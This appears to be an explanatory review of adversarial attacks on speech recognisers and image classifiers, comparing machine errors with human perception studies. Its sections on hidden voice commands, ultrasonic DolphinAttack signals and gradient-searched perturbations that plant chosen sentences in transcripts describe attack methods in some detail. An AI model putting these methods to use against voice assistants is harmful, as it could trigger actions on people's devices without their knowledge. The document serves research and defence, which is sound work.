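# Machine Errors in Speech, Voice and Text Recognition That People Would Not Make

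## What makes a recognition error unlike a human one

Recognition software turns a recording, a picture or a page into symbols that other programs can use. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text and is used in dictation, captions and voice assistants. Speaker recognition identifies whose voice a recording contains, and optical character recognition reads print and handwriting. Language models, which answer questions and write prose, take in typed text and can misread it in different ways. All of these systems make mistakes, most of which are unremarkable. For example, a dictation program may write "ice cream" when someone said "I scream" because the two phrases sound alike.

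An alien error is a recognition error whose output people cannot trace to any likeness they perceive in the input. Researchers have documented speech recognisers that transcribe a command from a clip that listeners take for noise, recognisers that write a polite sentence when nobody has spoken, voice checks that accept a stranger as a known speaker, and language models that treat gibberish as a clear request. The definition depends only on what people perceive. A clip of noise may well contain some regularity that ties it to the words in the transcript, but the error is still alien if listeners cannot hear that regularity.

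### Ordinary mistakes

People who mishear a word usually report another word that sounds like it, and speech recognisers often do the same. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) compares two transcripts of the same English telephone calls, one from Microsoft's best recogniser of the time and one from a commercial transcription firm. It measures both by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. On Switchboard, which contains calls between strangers, the recogniser's error rate was 5.8% and the firm's was 5.9%. On CallHome, which contains calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%.

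The software and the typists also tended to do badly on the same callers (a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome), and both mixed up the same short words, writing "is" for "was", "the" for "a" and "in" for "and". But the software was much more likely to write an acknowledgement such as "uhhuh" for a hesitation such as "uh". It did so 45 times on CallHome and 29 times on Switchboard, compared with five and four times for the typists. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that this is because speakers use "uh" to keep their turn and "uhhuh" to tell the other person to carry on. People attend to that difference, but the recogniser had no model of the dialogue. Still, "uh" and "uhhuh" sound alike, so people can understand how the error arose even though they seldom make it.

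Stolcke and Droppo also asked visitors at a speech-processing conference to guess which of two transcripts came from a person. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not reliably better than chance. Technical difficulties had ruled out playing the audio, so the visitors could not tell whether a wrong word resembled what the caller said. The human error rate used for comparison is also uncertain. When a team at IBM had several selected transcribers make 12 to 18 listening passes between them, the human error rate on CallHome was 6.8% instead of 11.3%.

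Networks can even share an illusion with people. In the McGurk effect, a listener who hears the syllable "ba" while watching lips form "ga" generally reports "da". Grasse and Tata (2024), in *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect*, tested several audiovisual speech networks on mismatched videos, such as the sound of "mail" over lips saying "deal". They checked whether each network's internal code for the video was closest to the spoken word, the lip-read word or a fusion of the two, here "nail". Every network gave some fused answers, and gave more after training on noisy speech. When Grasse and Tata varied the noise level in one network, fused answers increased until the background babble had about three times the power of the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of −5 dB). At ten times the power (−10 dB), fused answers disappeared and the network's answers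 matched the sound alone.

The fourteen students who took the same test chose the fused word more often than any network did, and chose the lip-read word less often. But the students still picked the "fused" word 74.4% of the time when they heard the sound alone with a blank screen, so much of their apparent fusion cannot have come from the lips. Grasse and Tata connect this with a theory that the effect reflects a default of the auditory system, but the recordings may have been ambiguous. The experiment supports the idea that similar factors strengthen the illusion in networks and people, but it provides little evidence of how strong the illusion is in people.

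Machines have also lagged well behind people at understanding difficult audio. In *Moravec's Paradox*, Noever and McKee (2025) assembled an "auditory Turing test" of 131 clips with overlapping voices, heavy noise, echoes and distorted timing. The best system, an audio version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved nine clips, or 6.9%. Versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, solved between one and six. Nine volunteers averaged 52%, with scores from 30% to 83%.

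The advertised total of 917 challenges appears to be the 131 clips multiplied by the seven models, and Noever and McKee elsewhere call human performance "near-perfect", although the human average was 52%. The gap between people and models is wide enough to hold despite these problems, at least for models of that generation, but it doesn't show what the audio models of late 2026 can do. A low score also doesn't show that the models' errors were unlike human ones, since people also miss words when two voices overlap. Stronger evidence is that in echoing rooms the software sometimes wrote a word twice, once for the voice and once for the echo, a mistake that Noever and McKee say no person would make.

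### How sound and text reach a network

A microphone measures air pressure many thousands of times a second, and the resulting list of numbers is the waveform. Most recognisers first convert the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. To do this, they cut the waveform into short overlapping slices, typically a few hundredths of a second long, and compute how much energy each slice contains at each frequency. A neural network can then process the grid much as it would a picture. The conversion discards part of the sound, so two quite different waveforms can produce nearly the same spectrogram. Some newer networks work on the waveform directly.

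The network then has to produce text, and there are two common ways of doing so. One is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For every slice of sound the network gives a probability to each letter and to a blank, which stands for "no new letter here" and appears below as a dash. A string of slice-by-slice choices might read "cc-aa-t". A fixed rule merges neighbouring repeats, which gives "c-a-t", and then deletes the blanks, which leaves "cat". The blank also protects genuine double letters: "hel-lo" collapses to "hello", but "hello" with no blank between the l's would collapse to "helo". Many strings collapse to the same word ("ccat--" and "c-aaat" also give "cat"), so the probability of a text y, given the sound x, is a sum over all of them:

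P(y | x) = Σ p₁(s₁) × p₂(s₂) × … × p_T(s_T)

Here s₁ to s_T are the symbols of one string that collapses to y, and p₁ to p_T are the probabilities the network gives them in slices 1 to T. None of these probabilities depends on the letters chosen for other slices.

The other way is a decoder, the part of a model that writes the output piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

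A decoder learns both which sounds go with which words and which words tend to follow others. It usually handles text as tokens, units that a model treats as single symbols. A common word may be one token, while a rarer one such as "unhappiness" may split into two or three. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Language models that read typed text also receive these numbers rather than the shapes of the letters.

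A small Dutch study shows how a decoder can change a recogniser's errors. In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) ran several recognisers on eleven minutes of speech from ten older adults talking to a health chatbot, and printed ten of the worst transcripts. Several were of the greeting "goedemiddag" (good afternoon). A wav2vec2 model, of a type that normally uses CTC, wrote "goede midda", which is not quite Dutch but is close to the sound. Voxtral, which has a decoder, wrote real words, "groen de medaillon" (green the medallion), that still sound recognisably like the greeting. A version of Whisper wrote "ik ben benieuwd" (I am curious), which does not sound like it.

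Another version of Whisper turned "gaat wel" (it's okay) into ten Dutch words that thank the audience for watching and say goodbye until next time. With ten edits for two spoken words, the word error rate is 5, or 500%. Van Dijk and colleagues trace the farewell to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data. They explain that, more generally, when the sound is noisy, a decoder may write words that its training makes likely, whatever the speaker said. The example is clear, but ten speakers are far too few to show how often this happens.

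### Two errors from image recognition

Much of the vocabulary for alien errors comes from work on pictures, and two results from that field serve as points of comparison for sound and text. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence, confidence being the share of its total score that a classifier assigns to one label. They then computed, for every value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and moved each value a tiny distance in the harmful direction:

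x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

In this formula x is the image, y the correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the cost that training tries to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows which direction to change each value in the image to raise the cost, and the sign function keeps that direction but discards the size. The step ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although to a person it looks like the same photograph of a panda.

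An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err, and the change added to the original input is called the perturbation. A perturbation need not look like the thing the model mistakes the input for. The one that made GoogLeNet label a panda a gibbon looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled the static alone "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed such errors to the networks' largely linear behaviour, which is one of several proposed causes.

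In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images without starting from a picture of an object. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps those that score best, in this case those that AlexNet, a network trained on 1,000 categories of photograph, classified with the most confidence. Some runs altered pixels one by one and produced images resembling television static. Even after 20,000 generations, the median confidence for these was only 21.59%, although for 45 categories an image reached 99% or more. Other runs used an encoding that favours symmetry and repetition, and produced patterns of stripes, blobs and grids. After 5,000 generations their median confidence was 88.11%, about what AlexNet gives to real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues called the results "fooling images" and described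 them as unrecognisable to people.

That description was a little too strong. The image that AlexNet labelled "baseball" has red stitching on a white ground, the "starfish" has orange against blue, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues admit in the same paper that the labels for many of the patterned images start to make sense once people are told them. When they removed some of the repeated elements, AlexNet's confidence often dropped slightly, so the label did depend on those visible features.

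### Four kinds of alien error

The panda and the baseball are opposite kinds of error. Let f(x) be the machine's answer to an input x, and h(x) what people report. Excessive sensitivity means that the model's output changes although people perceive no relevant change in the input: h(x′) = h(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x). The panda is the standard example. Excessive invariance means that the output stays the same although people perceive the input as different or meaningless: f(x′) = f(x), but h(x′) ≠ h(x). For example, AlexNet labeled a pattern of red lines as a baseball. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) makes much the same distinction between "perturbed" and "fooling" adversarial examples, and applies it to sound as well as pictures.

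A noticeable change to an input, such as a crackle in a recording, is not "relevant" in the definition of excessive sensitivity if people still take the input to mean the same thing. In the listening test of *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners rated 82% of the original recordings as clean, but only 36% of the altered ones, even when the alteration followed a model of what human hearing overlooks. Many could therefore tell that the sound was not quite right, but they still wrote down the sentence the speaker had said, and in the vast majority of cases they heard none of the words that the attack was meant to plant in the machine's transcript.

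Hallucination is fluent output with no basis in the input, like Whisper's "thanks for watching". It differs from excessive invariance in where the output comes from, although one might say that the model treats a mumbled "gaat wel" as if it were the end of a video. The label on the evolved baseball image depended on red stitching in the image, whereas nothing in "gaat wel" resembles a farewell, and the decoder learned to produce one from text. In practice, hallucinations are hard to identify from the transcript alone. Van Dijk and colleagues sorted their ten examples into five mishearings and five hallucinations by looking for likeness in sound or meaning, but another reader could fairly dispute one of the supposed mishearings, in which "goedemiddag" becomes "poet hem in oranje".

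The last kind of error arises because the machine receives something different from what people perceive. Some microphones pick up ultrasound, so a command can reach a voice assistant at frequencies people cannot hear. In text, the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look identical on most screens but have different character codes. The recogniser may be handling its input correctly in these cases, so the failure is little evidence of how it processes sounds or words. The remedy may also be simple. Lepori and Firestone note that the developers of one ultrasonic attack proposed restricting the system to the range of human hearing.

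### Evidence about people

Saying that a machine's error is unlike a human one is a claim about people, so it needs evidence about people. They must receive the same input as the machine under comparable conditions, and must fail to connect it with the machine's answer even when the test gives them a fair chance to do so. Much early work did not meet this standard, because it either assumed that nobody could recognise the input or asked people to describe it freely.

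Free description is a demanding test, because people often perceive more than they can put into words. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used a forced-choice test instead. They showed 200 people 48 of the patterned fooling images, each with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another image, and asked which label was AlexNet's. Participants picked the right one 74% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

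People could make this sort of choice with very little perception, picking "bagel" over "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob simply because bagels are that colour. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran a second version in which the rival label was the network's own second choice, so the options for the blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". People still sided with the network's first choice on 71% of the images. In another version, people saw all 48 labels and were asked only "What is this?", with no mention of a machine, and 90% of them agreed with AlexNet more often than chance.

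By the definition above, many fooling images are not fully alien, because people can trace the label to something they see. The network's confidence is still strange. Few people would call a golden blob a bagel unprompted, and fewer would be nearly certain of it. But the comparison is not quite equal, because AlexNet has to divide its whole score among 1,000 object categories and has none for "a pattern", which is what a person would say when free to say anything. A forced choice puts people under the same restriction. Adding a category does not reliably solve the problem, though. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained a network for handwritten digits with an extra category for fooling images, they could still evolve new images that fooled it, even after many rounds.

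The same reasoning applies to sound. Lepori and Firestone took a type of synthetic command that earlier listeners had been unable to transcribe, and played each clip forwards and backwards. In 70.6% of cases, participants identified which version contained English. When the clips posed small sums, such as "six minus two", participants chose the right one of two answers in 64.6% of trials. They plainly perceived something in the clips that the transcription test had not detected.

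A forced-choice test gives much stronger evidence that an error is unlike a human one when people rarely choose the machine's answer. In the survey reported in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), 25 people listened to each altered clip three times. After the first play, they said whether anything sounded abnormal. After the second, they learned that the clip contained a voice and tried to write down its words. After the third, they had a list of phrases to choose from. Nobody heard the phrase that the machine transcribed, and for five of the six clips only one or two people picked it from the list.

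The order of those questions matters because a hint changes what people hear. Lepori and Firestone point out that a hidden command is easier to make out once listeners know what it is, so a test that reveals the answer too early will make the error look more human than it is. The time people are given also affects the result. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), one team produced perturbed images that also fooled people, but only when people saw them briefly. Participants who can study a picture or replay a clip for as long as they like have an advantage over people in ordinary life, who usually hear a sentence once.

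## Commands that people hear as noise

A hidden voice command is a sound that a speech recogniser transcribes as an instruction but people hear as noise. Someone could play one in a video or over a lift's loudspeaker, and nearby phones might carry out the instruction without their owners realising that the sound contained words. These commands show excessive invariance, because the machine's transcript stays the same even when the speech is altered so much that people can't understand it.

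Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, made commands that people hear as noise in two ways. They degraded spoken commands to attack Google's recogniser, whose inner workings they did not know. They also computed sounds from scratch to attack CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose parameters they could all read. Listeners understood the degraded speech far better than the computed sounds.

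### Degraded speech

The attack on Google's recogniser exploits the way most recognisers of the time prepared sound, which is easiest to follow in Sphinx. Sphinx cuts a recording into overlapping frames of 410 samples (26 milliseconds) and starts a new frame every 160 samples. For each frame it calculates the energy at 257 frequencies, adds up the energies in 40 bands, takes the logarithm of each sum, and condenses the 40 logarithms into 13 numbers, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs):

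MFCC(x) = C log(B ‖Ax‖²)

Here x is the frame, the matrix A breaks it into frequencies, B groups the frequencies into bands, and C produces the final 13 numbers. The squaring and the logarithm act on each number separately. Since each frame adds 160 new samples, Sphinx keeps about one number for every twelve samples it receives. It then works out how the 13 numbers change over time, but this recovers none of the information about the sound that they lost. Many different sounds must therefore produce nearly the same numbers.

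Carlini and colleagues degraded a command by computing its MFCCs and turning these back into sound, with noise added. The new sound keeps the features a recogniser uses but loses much of the other information a listener might use. The method came from *Cocaine Noodles*, a paper published the previous year by Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues did not know Google's settings, so they adjusted four of their own by hand, including the frame length and the number of coefficients. They looked for a version that the phone still obeyed but that they could not make out themselves.

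The researchers played three commands to an Android phone and an iPhone from about three metres away, over recorded background noise. Paid online workers transcribed the commands, and four of the researchers judged whether each transcript had the right meaning. No worker heard both the normal and the degraded version of the same command.

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, degraded | People, normal | People, degraded |
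|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Only "OK Google" worked as intended. Degrading "turn on airplane mode" made it harder for both phones and people to recognize. People understood the degraded version of "call 911" slightly better than the normal one, while the phones recognized it less than half the time. Carlini and colleagues had thought this clip unintelligible. They mention that knowing the words may have affected their judgment, but that should have made the clip seem clearer to them. Their other suggestion, that Americans know the phrase so well that they are ready to hear it, fits the result better.

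Carlini and colleagues tested a defence that deleted a random 8% of the samples in each recording. The share of degraded sentences that Google's recogniser transcribed correctly fell from 41.7% to 26.6%, while its accuracy on normal speech fell by only about 1%. This difference may help explain why the degraded commands worked at all. Normal speech contains more cues than a recogniser needs, so losing some has little effect. The degraded commands contain few extra cues, which puts them near the limit of what the machine can transcribe as well as what people can understand.

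### Sounds computed from scratch

When Carlini and colleagues repeated the degrading method on Sphinx with exact knowledge of its settings, the results were no harder for people to understand. They made progress when they stopped using the original recording and started from the text of a command instead. They looked up the command's phonemes (the distinct speech sounds that make up its words) and searched for a waveform that Sphinx would match to that sequence, whether or not it sounded like a voice. They also gave each phoneme only four frames, compared with about a dozen in natural speech, because Sphinx recognizes speech this fast much better than people do.

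Sphinx uses a hidden Markov model rather than a neural network. This statistical model steps through the beginning, middle and end of each phoneme in order, and describes the features expected in each of these states with eight bell curves. An explanation of alien errors that applies only to deep networks, such as AlexNet or GoogLeNet, therefore cannot cover this case.

The search took 32 hours for the command "okay google, take a picture". Much of that time went into correcting for the loudspeaker, which distorted the computed sound so much that Sphinx could not transcribe it at first. Carlini and colleagues had to play, record and adjust each frame 50 times. They then played the finished command 100 times in a quiet room, half a metre from a microphone, and Sphinx recognised it 82 times.

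Only one of the 377 transcripts that online workers wrote of these sounds had the right meaning, compared with 230 of 310 transcripts of a phrase that a person had spoken naturally. Three quarters of the transcripts of the computed commands had no word in common with the original. When a transcript only had to match at least half of the phonemes, 10% passed.

In a further test, Carlini and colleagues placed a computed command between two sentences in a human voice and asked workers to transcribe the clip. Only 24% tried to transcribe the command. Carlini and colleagues concluded that most workers believed the sound was not speech. The test doesn't quite show this, since a worker who heard a garbled voice but couldn't make out any words might also have left it out.

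### Why different sounds give the same features

The 32-hour search produced a command for one recogniser and one loudspeaker. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) made distorted commands in seconds and tried them on twelve systems, without using any knowledge of the systems' models. They relied on the fact that almost every recogniser discards some information while preparing the sound.

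Phase is the clearest example. Any short piece of sound is a sum of pure tones, and each tone has a strength and a phase, which is the point in its cycle at which it starts. The Fourier transform, the standard method for finding these tones, gives each frequency a pair of numbers, a and b. The strength depends on both:

strength = √(a² + b²)

The phase is the angle at which the point (a, b) lies. Suppose one recording has a = 3 and b = 4 at some frequency, and another has a = 5 and b = 0. Both have a strength of 5, but their tones start at different points in the cycle. A recogniser that keeps only the strengths receives the same number in both cases. If an attacker picks new phases at random for all the frequencies, the peaks of the tones fall in different places and the waveform changes shape, but the strengths stay the same. Abdullah and colleagues explain that people do notice the change,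 because it makes a smooth sound erratic, and people hear erratic sounds as noise.

Their most successful method was even simpler. They cut a recording into pieces no more than a few milliseconds long and reversed each one. This changes the phases of the tones in each piece but not their strengths. They could also speed the command up, or add loud tones above 8,000 Hz. A recogniser normally filters out such high tones first, so the added sound can drown out the words for a listener without affecting the transcript.

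The distorted recording's features are similar to the original's but not identical, because a recogniser's frames, usually about 20 milliseconds long, do not line up with the reversed pieces. Shorter pieces sounded worse to people, but none of the systems could transcribe recordings with pieces shorter than one millisecond. Random phases worked less often than reversal, and Abdullah and colleagues attributed this to not knowing how each system carried out its Fourier transform.

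Ten of the twelve systems transcribed speech, including services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and the other two identified speakers. Abdullah and colleagues found at least one distorted version of every phrase they tried on each system that the system accepted. This is weaker evidence than a high success rate would be, because they generated many versions of each phrase and kept the most distorted one that passed. When played through a loudspeaker a foot from the microphone, the chosen clips for all four phrases worked on Google's and Microsoft's recognisers, but only two worked on Wit.ai's.

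The explanation can also apply to Mozilla's DeepSpeech, one of the ten recognisers that accepted the clips. Abdullah and colleagues write that DeepSpeech has no predefined signal processing, but also that its network receives spectrograms. An ordinary spectrogram leaves out the phase. Today's recognisers that start from spectrograms lose it too, though this alone doesn't show that they would accept these particular clips.

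Abdullah and colleagues did not test any listeners. They relied on published findings about hearing instead, objecting that differences in age, first language, hearing and equipment can all affect the result of an online test. Their objection is a good reason to run a better listening test, but it doesn't replace one. On the website with their clips, they warn that listeners will understand the sound immediately once they know the text, so they withhold the text. The words are evidently still audible, but how often people recognize them without help has not been measured.

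This mechanism has no close counterpart in the fooling images. As Abdullah and colleagues note, modern image networks work directly on the pixels, so no fixed formula discards most of the picture first. AlexNet labelled a striped pattern "baseball" because of what it had learned from photographs, whereas a recogniser that ignores phase does so because of the formula an engineer chose. Learned layers discard information too, as work on model metamers shows, but more training cannot restore what the formula has already removed.

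### What listeners can still make out

Lepori and Firestone doubted that people hear nothing in a clip just because they cannot transcribe it. To test this, they generated new clips with the original code for the harder of Carlini and colleagues' two methods, which computes sounds from phonemes. They left out the corrections for playing the sound through a loudspeaker, expecting this to make the clips as hard to understand as possible.

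In a first test of free transcription, people who could play each clip once transcribed 0.6% of the clips correctly, and a separate group who could replay them as often as they liked got none right. With ordinary synthetic speech, people got 97% right after one play and 99.1% right with unlimited replays.

The main study had five experiments, each with 100 new participants. Lepori and Firestone preregistered them, fixing the design, the sample size and the rules for excluding people before collecting the data. In every experiment, participants chose between two answers, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The 2022 journal version gives the same five percentages as the preprint.

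In the first experiment, participants compared clips played forwards and backwards, and picked out the English version 70.6% of the time. The 54 clips contained well-known phrases and sequences, such as "laughter is the best medicine" or the numbers from one to twelve. Playing a clip backwards keeps its length, loudness and mixture of frequencies, so participants could not use those to tell the versions apart.

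The attention checks had excluded many people, leaving 56 in the analysis. A repeat with clearer instructions kept 73 people and gave a lower figure, 63.8%. Lepori and Firestone also ran the test on the five clips that Carlini and colleagues had published. People chose correctly 68.9% of the time, so the result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the new clips.

People can choose between two clips just by judging which sounds more like speech. In the second experiment, participants heard a single clip, either forwards or backwards, and had to say whether it was speech. They were right in 62.2% of trials, and did about equally well on forward and backward clips. But they might have told the clips apart without recognising a word, because natural sounds tend to start sharply and fade slowly, and reversed sounds do the opposite.

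The remaining experiments tested understanding. In the third, Lepori and Firestone took the 20 phrases that people had classified best in the second experiment and removed the last word of each. A participant might hear "It is no use crying over spilled" and choose between "milk" and "medicine". The average score was 67.6%. No clip contained either answer, so participants could not succeed by matching an answer's sound to part of it.

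Participants could still have used the answers as hints. Someone who sees "medicine" may think of "laughter is the best medicine", play the clip again and find that it fits. Lepori and Firestone ran a fourth experiment in which the answers appeared only after the clip had finished. Participants scored 67.8% overall, and 69.8% on trials where they had played the clip only once, so they must have made out at least some of the words before they had any hint.

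The fifth experiment was more demanding because the answer to a sum depends on every word. Participants got 64.6% of the spoken sums right. Lepori and Firestone considered whether people could have done this after hearing only "minus", since a subtraction is more likely to have a small answer. They looked separately at trials where that strategy would give the wrong answer, such as "nine minus zero" with the choices nine and four. Participants got 67.8% of these right, so they were not simply guessing from the word "plus" or "minus".

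Lepori and Firestone conclude that people could reliably understand most or all of the content of these clips. The percentages do not support quite so much. Suppose that a participant either knows the answer to a sum or tosses a coin. If p is the share of sums that people know, their expected score is

p + (1 − p)/2

A score of 64.6% then corresponds to a p of about 0.29, meaning that people would know the answer in fewer than three trials in ten and guess in the rest. This is only a rough guide, because real listeners probably had partial knowledge in many trials, but it shows that people can score above chance while being far from reliably understanding what they hear.

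The conditions also favoured the listeners. They knew that a message was hidden in the sound, they were paying attention, and most of the phrases were familiar. In the last experiment, they knew they would hear two digits and either "plus" or "minus", which left 110 possible sums. Someone who hears a burst of noise from a television has no reason to listen for English in it. Lepori and Firestone reply, reasonably, that commands to a phone also come from a small vocabulary, and that for security it may be enough if the owner notices that something in the noise sounds like speech. The experiments did not test whether an unprepared listener would notice even that.

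An above-chance score is also weak evidence of how people arrive at their answers. Sphinx matches frames to stored descriptions of phonemes, while a listener may pick up the rhythm of a sentence, catch one vowel and work out the rest from knowing the phrase. The two can therefore agree on the words without using the same evidence in the sound. But the experiments do rule out the claim that these clips are pure noise to people. Many hidden commands only partly meet the definition of an alien error, because listeners can sometimes trace the transcript to something they hear, though they rarely work out the words without help.

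### The same dispute about images

Psychologists have had a similar argument about pictures. Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments on five collections of adversarial images, including the tests with AlexNet's labels for patterned images, and found that people tended to choose the machine's label over the alternatives. They suggested that human intuition may be a surprisingly good guide to how machines misclassify things.

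Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) disagreed in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They reanalysed the earlier results and found that the agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely between participants and between images. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

In five experiments, Dujmović and colleagues varied the images, the answer choices, the algorithm that generated the images and the network's training data. Agreement between people and the network depended on all of these factors, and it dropped to near chance when the researchers controlled for them. People seldom chose the network's label even when several networks gave an image the same label with high confidence, especially if the other answers shared some superficial feature with the image.

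The choice of wrong answers therefore matters a great deal. Zhou and Firestone's harder test used the network's second choice as the rival label, but people may find another label more tempting. Lepori and Firestone write, for example, that if people consistently preferred "chainlink fence" for the red lines that AlexNet labels "baseball", that would be good evidence that people and the network represent the image differently.

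Both sides can be right about their own data. People do perceive features, such as colour, that connect some of these images with their labels. But perceiving a feature that fits many objects equally well is not the same as recognising one of them. A test of whether people see a bagel in a golden blob has to offer them other golden objects to choose from.

The sound experiments are less open to this objection. "Milk" and "medicine" have no colour or texture that could match a clip, and neither word occurs in it, so participants had to recognise part of the phrase to do better than chance. But Lepori and Firestone picked the wrong words at random from their other phrases. A wrong word from a phrase that shares several words with the correct phrase would be harder to reject, and scores might well fall, as they did with images.

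Small changes to a photograph can make a network label an elephant "clock". In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that such changes also bias the choices people make between images, even though most people would dismiss them as flaws in the picture, if they noticed them at all.

The bias in people is slight. The network confidently labels the picture a clock, while a person would still describe it as an elephant. The result does count against the idea that people don't respond to anything in the perturbations. It doesn't necessarily apply to small perturbations of clear speech, which are a different kind of attack from the hidden commands and need their own listening tests.

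### Ultrasonic commands

Some hidden commands really are inaudible. In DolphinAttack, which Zhang, Yan and colleagues published in 2017, a loudspeaker plays a command at frequencies too high for people to hear. Lepori and Firestone accept that people would not understand it in even the most sensitive listening test. The device still picks up the command because of how its microphone works.

The attacker starts with an ordinary recording of a command, m(t), and uses it to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone of frequency f:

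s(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos(2πft)

All the energy of this signal lies close to f, so if f is high enough, people hear nothing. An ideal microphone would produce an electrical copy of s(t), and a filter would remove it. Real microphones are slightly non-linear, which means that their output also contains a small amount of the square of the input. Squaring the signal gives

s(t)² = ½(1 + m(t))² + ½(1 + m(t))² cos(4πft)

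The second term is again ultrasonic, and the filter removes it. The first term equals ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)², where ½ is a constant, m(t) is the original spoken command, now at ordinary speech frequencies, and ½m(t)² is distortion. The recogniser receives a voice saying the command and transcribes it. A person who listened to the microphone's output would hear the voice too.

The recogniser has therefore interpreted the signal it received correctly. People can't hear an ultrasonic command, but the recogniser receives it as clear speech. The reverse is true of the high tones that Abdullah and colleagues added to their clips, which people hear and the recogniser filters out.

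Abdullah and colleagues remark that ultrasound is easy to filter out, but the filter has to act before the microphone turns the command into speech, because in the finished recording the command lies among the ordinary speech frequencies. Lepori and Firestone cite the attack's developers, who suggest modifying the microphone to suppress ultrasound. The recogniser would then need no change.

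## A recording changed slightly so that a machine writes another sentence

People who hear a hidden command usually notice a strange noise, even if they can't make out any words. A targeted perturbation is less noticeable. The attacker adds a faint sound to an ordinary recording so that people still hear the original sentence or song, but a recogniser writes a different sentence chosen by the attacker. This error is a case of excessive sensitivity, and it is the closest audio equivalent of the panda image that GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon.

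### Searching for the perturbation

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated the attack on Mozilla's DeepSpeech, which uses CTC and gives each letter a probability fifty times a second. They could plant a sentence that sounded nothing like the original. The best earlier method for planting text in ordinary speech worked only when the planted phrase sounded like the real one, so a person might have confused the two as well.

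They looked for a perturbation δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t)

Here x is the recording, a list of numbers with 16,000 for each second of sound, and t is the target sentence. ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in δ, so it penalises loud perturbations. ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that DeepSpeech gives to the target sentence, so it falls to zero as the target becomes certain. The constant c sets how much the target matters compared with the loudness.

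The search uses gradient descent. A computer works out how a small change to each number in the recording would affect the sum, changes all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with the new recording. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 of these steps. They had to trace the effect of each number through the MFCC calculation as well as the network, so they needed to know all of DeepSpeech's parameters. They also capped the perturbation's loudness, and lowered the cap each time they found a solution until they could find no more. Making one altered recording took about an hour on a single graphics card.

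Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings of people speaking, picked ten wrong sentences at random for each, and altered the recordings slightly to make DeepSpeech write those sentences. DeepSpeech wrote the chosen sentence exactly in every case. The method also worked on classical music, and it could make DeepSpeech write nothing while someone was talking. Silence was the easiest target, which may partly explain why long recordings were easier to alter than short ones. In a long recording, the attacker can suppress unwanted sounds and keep a sequence close to the target, while in a short one the attacker has to add sounds.

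A single step in the direction of the gradient, the method Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, did not produce a chosen sentence. The loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off well short of the target. Carlini and Wagner took this as preliminary evidence that audio adversarial examples have different properties from those in images, because the MFCC calculation and the network's many layers respond less linearly. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the step that altered the panda only moved the image away from the correct label, and nobody had chosen "gibbon" in advance. Carlini and Wagner found that a single step could also make DeepSpeech write something wrong when no particular sentence was required.

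### How loud the perturbation is

On average, the perturbations were 31 dB quieter than the recordings, and most were between 15 and 45 dB quieter. Decibels are easier to judge as a ratio. If P is the average power of a sound and A its average amplitude (how far the waveform swings), the signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_x / P_δ) = 20 log₁₀(A_x / A_δ)

At an SNR of 30 dB, the perturbation's amplitude is about 3% of the recording's (10^(−30/20) ≈ 0.032). Its power is 0.1% of the recording's, because power is proportional to the square of amplitude.

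The choice between these ratios can make a perturbation seem smaller than it is. Carlini and Wagner describe their altered recordings as more than 99.9% similar to the originals, which fits the power ratio at 31 dB. *CommanderSong* (2018), a paper on hiding commands in songs, reports SNRs of 14 to 18.6 dB and calls this a perturbation of less than 4%. That is also a power ratio, and the perturbation's amplitude was 12% to 20% of the song's.

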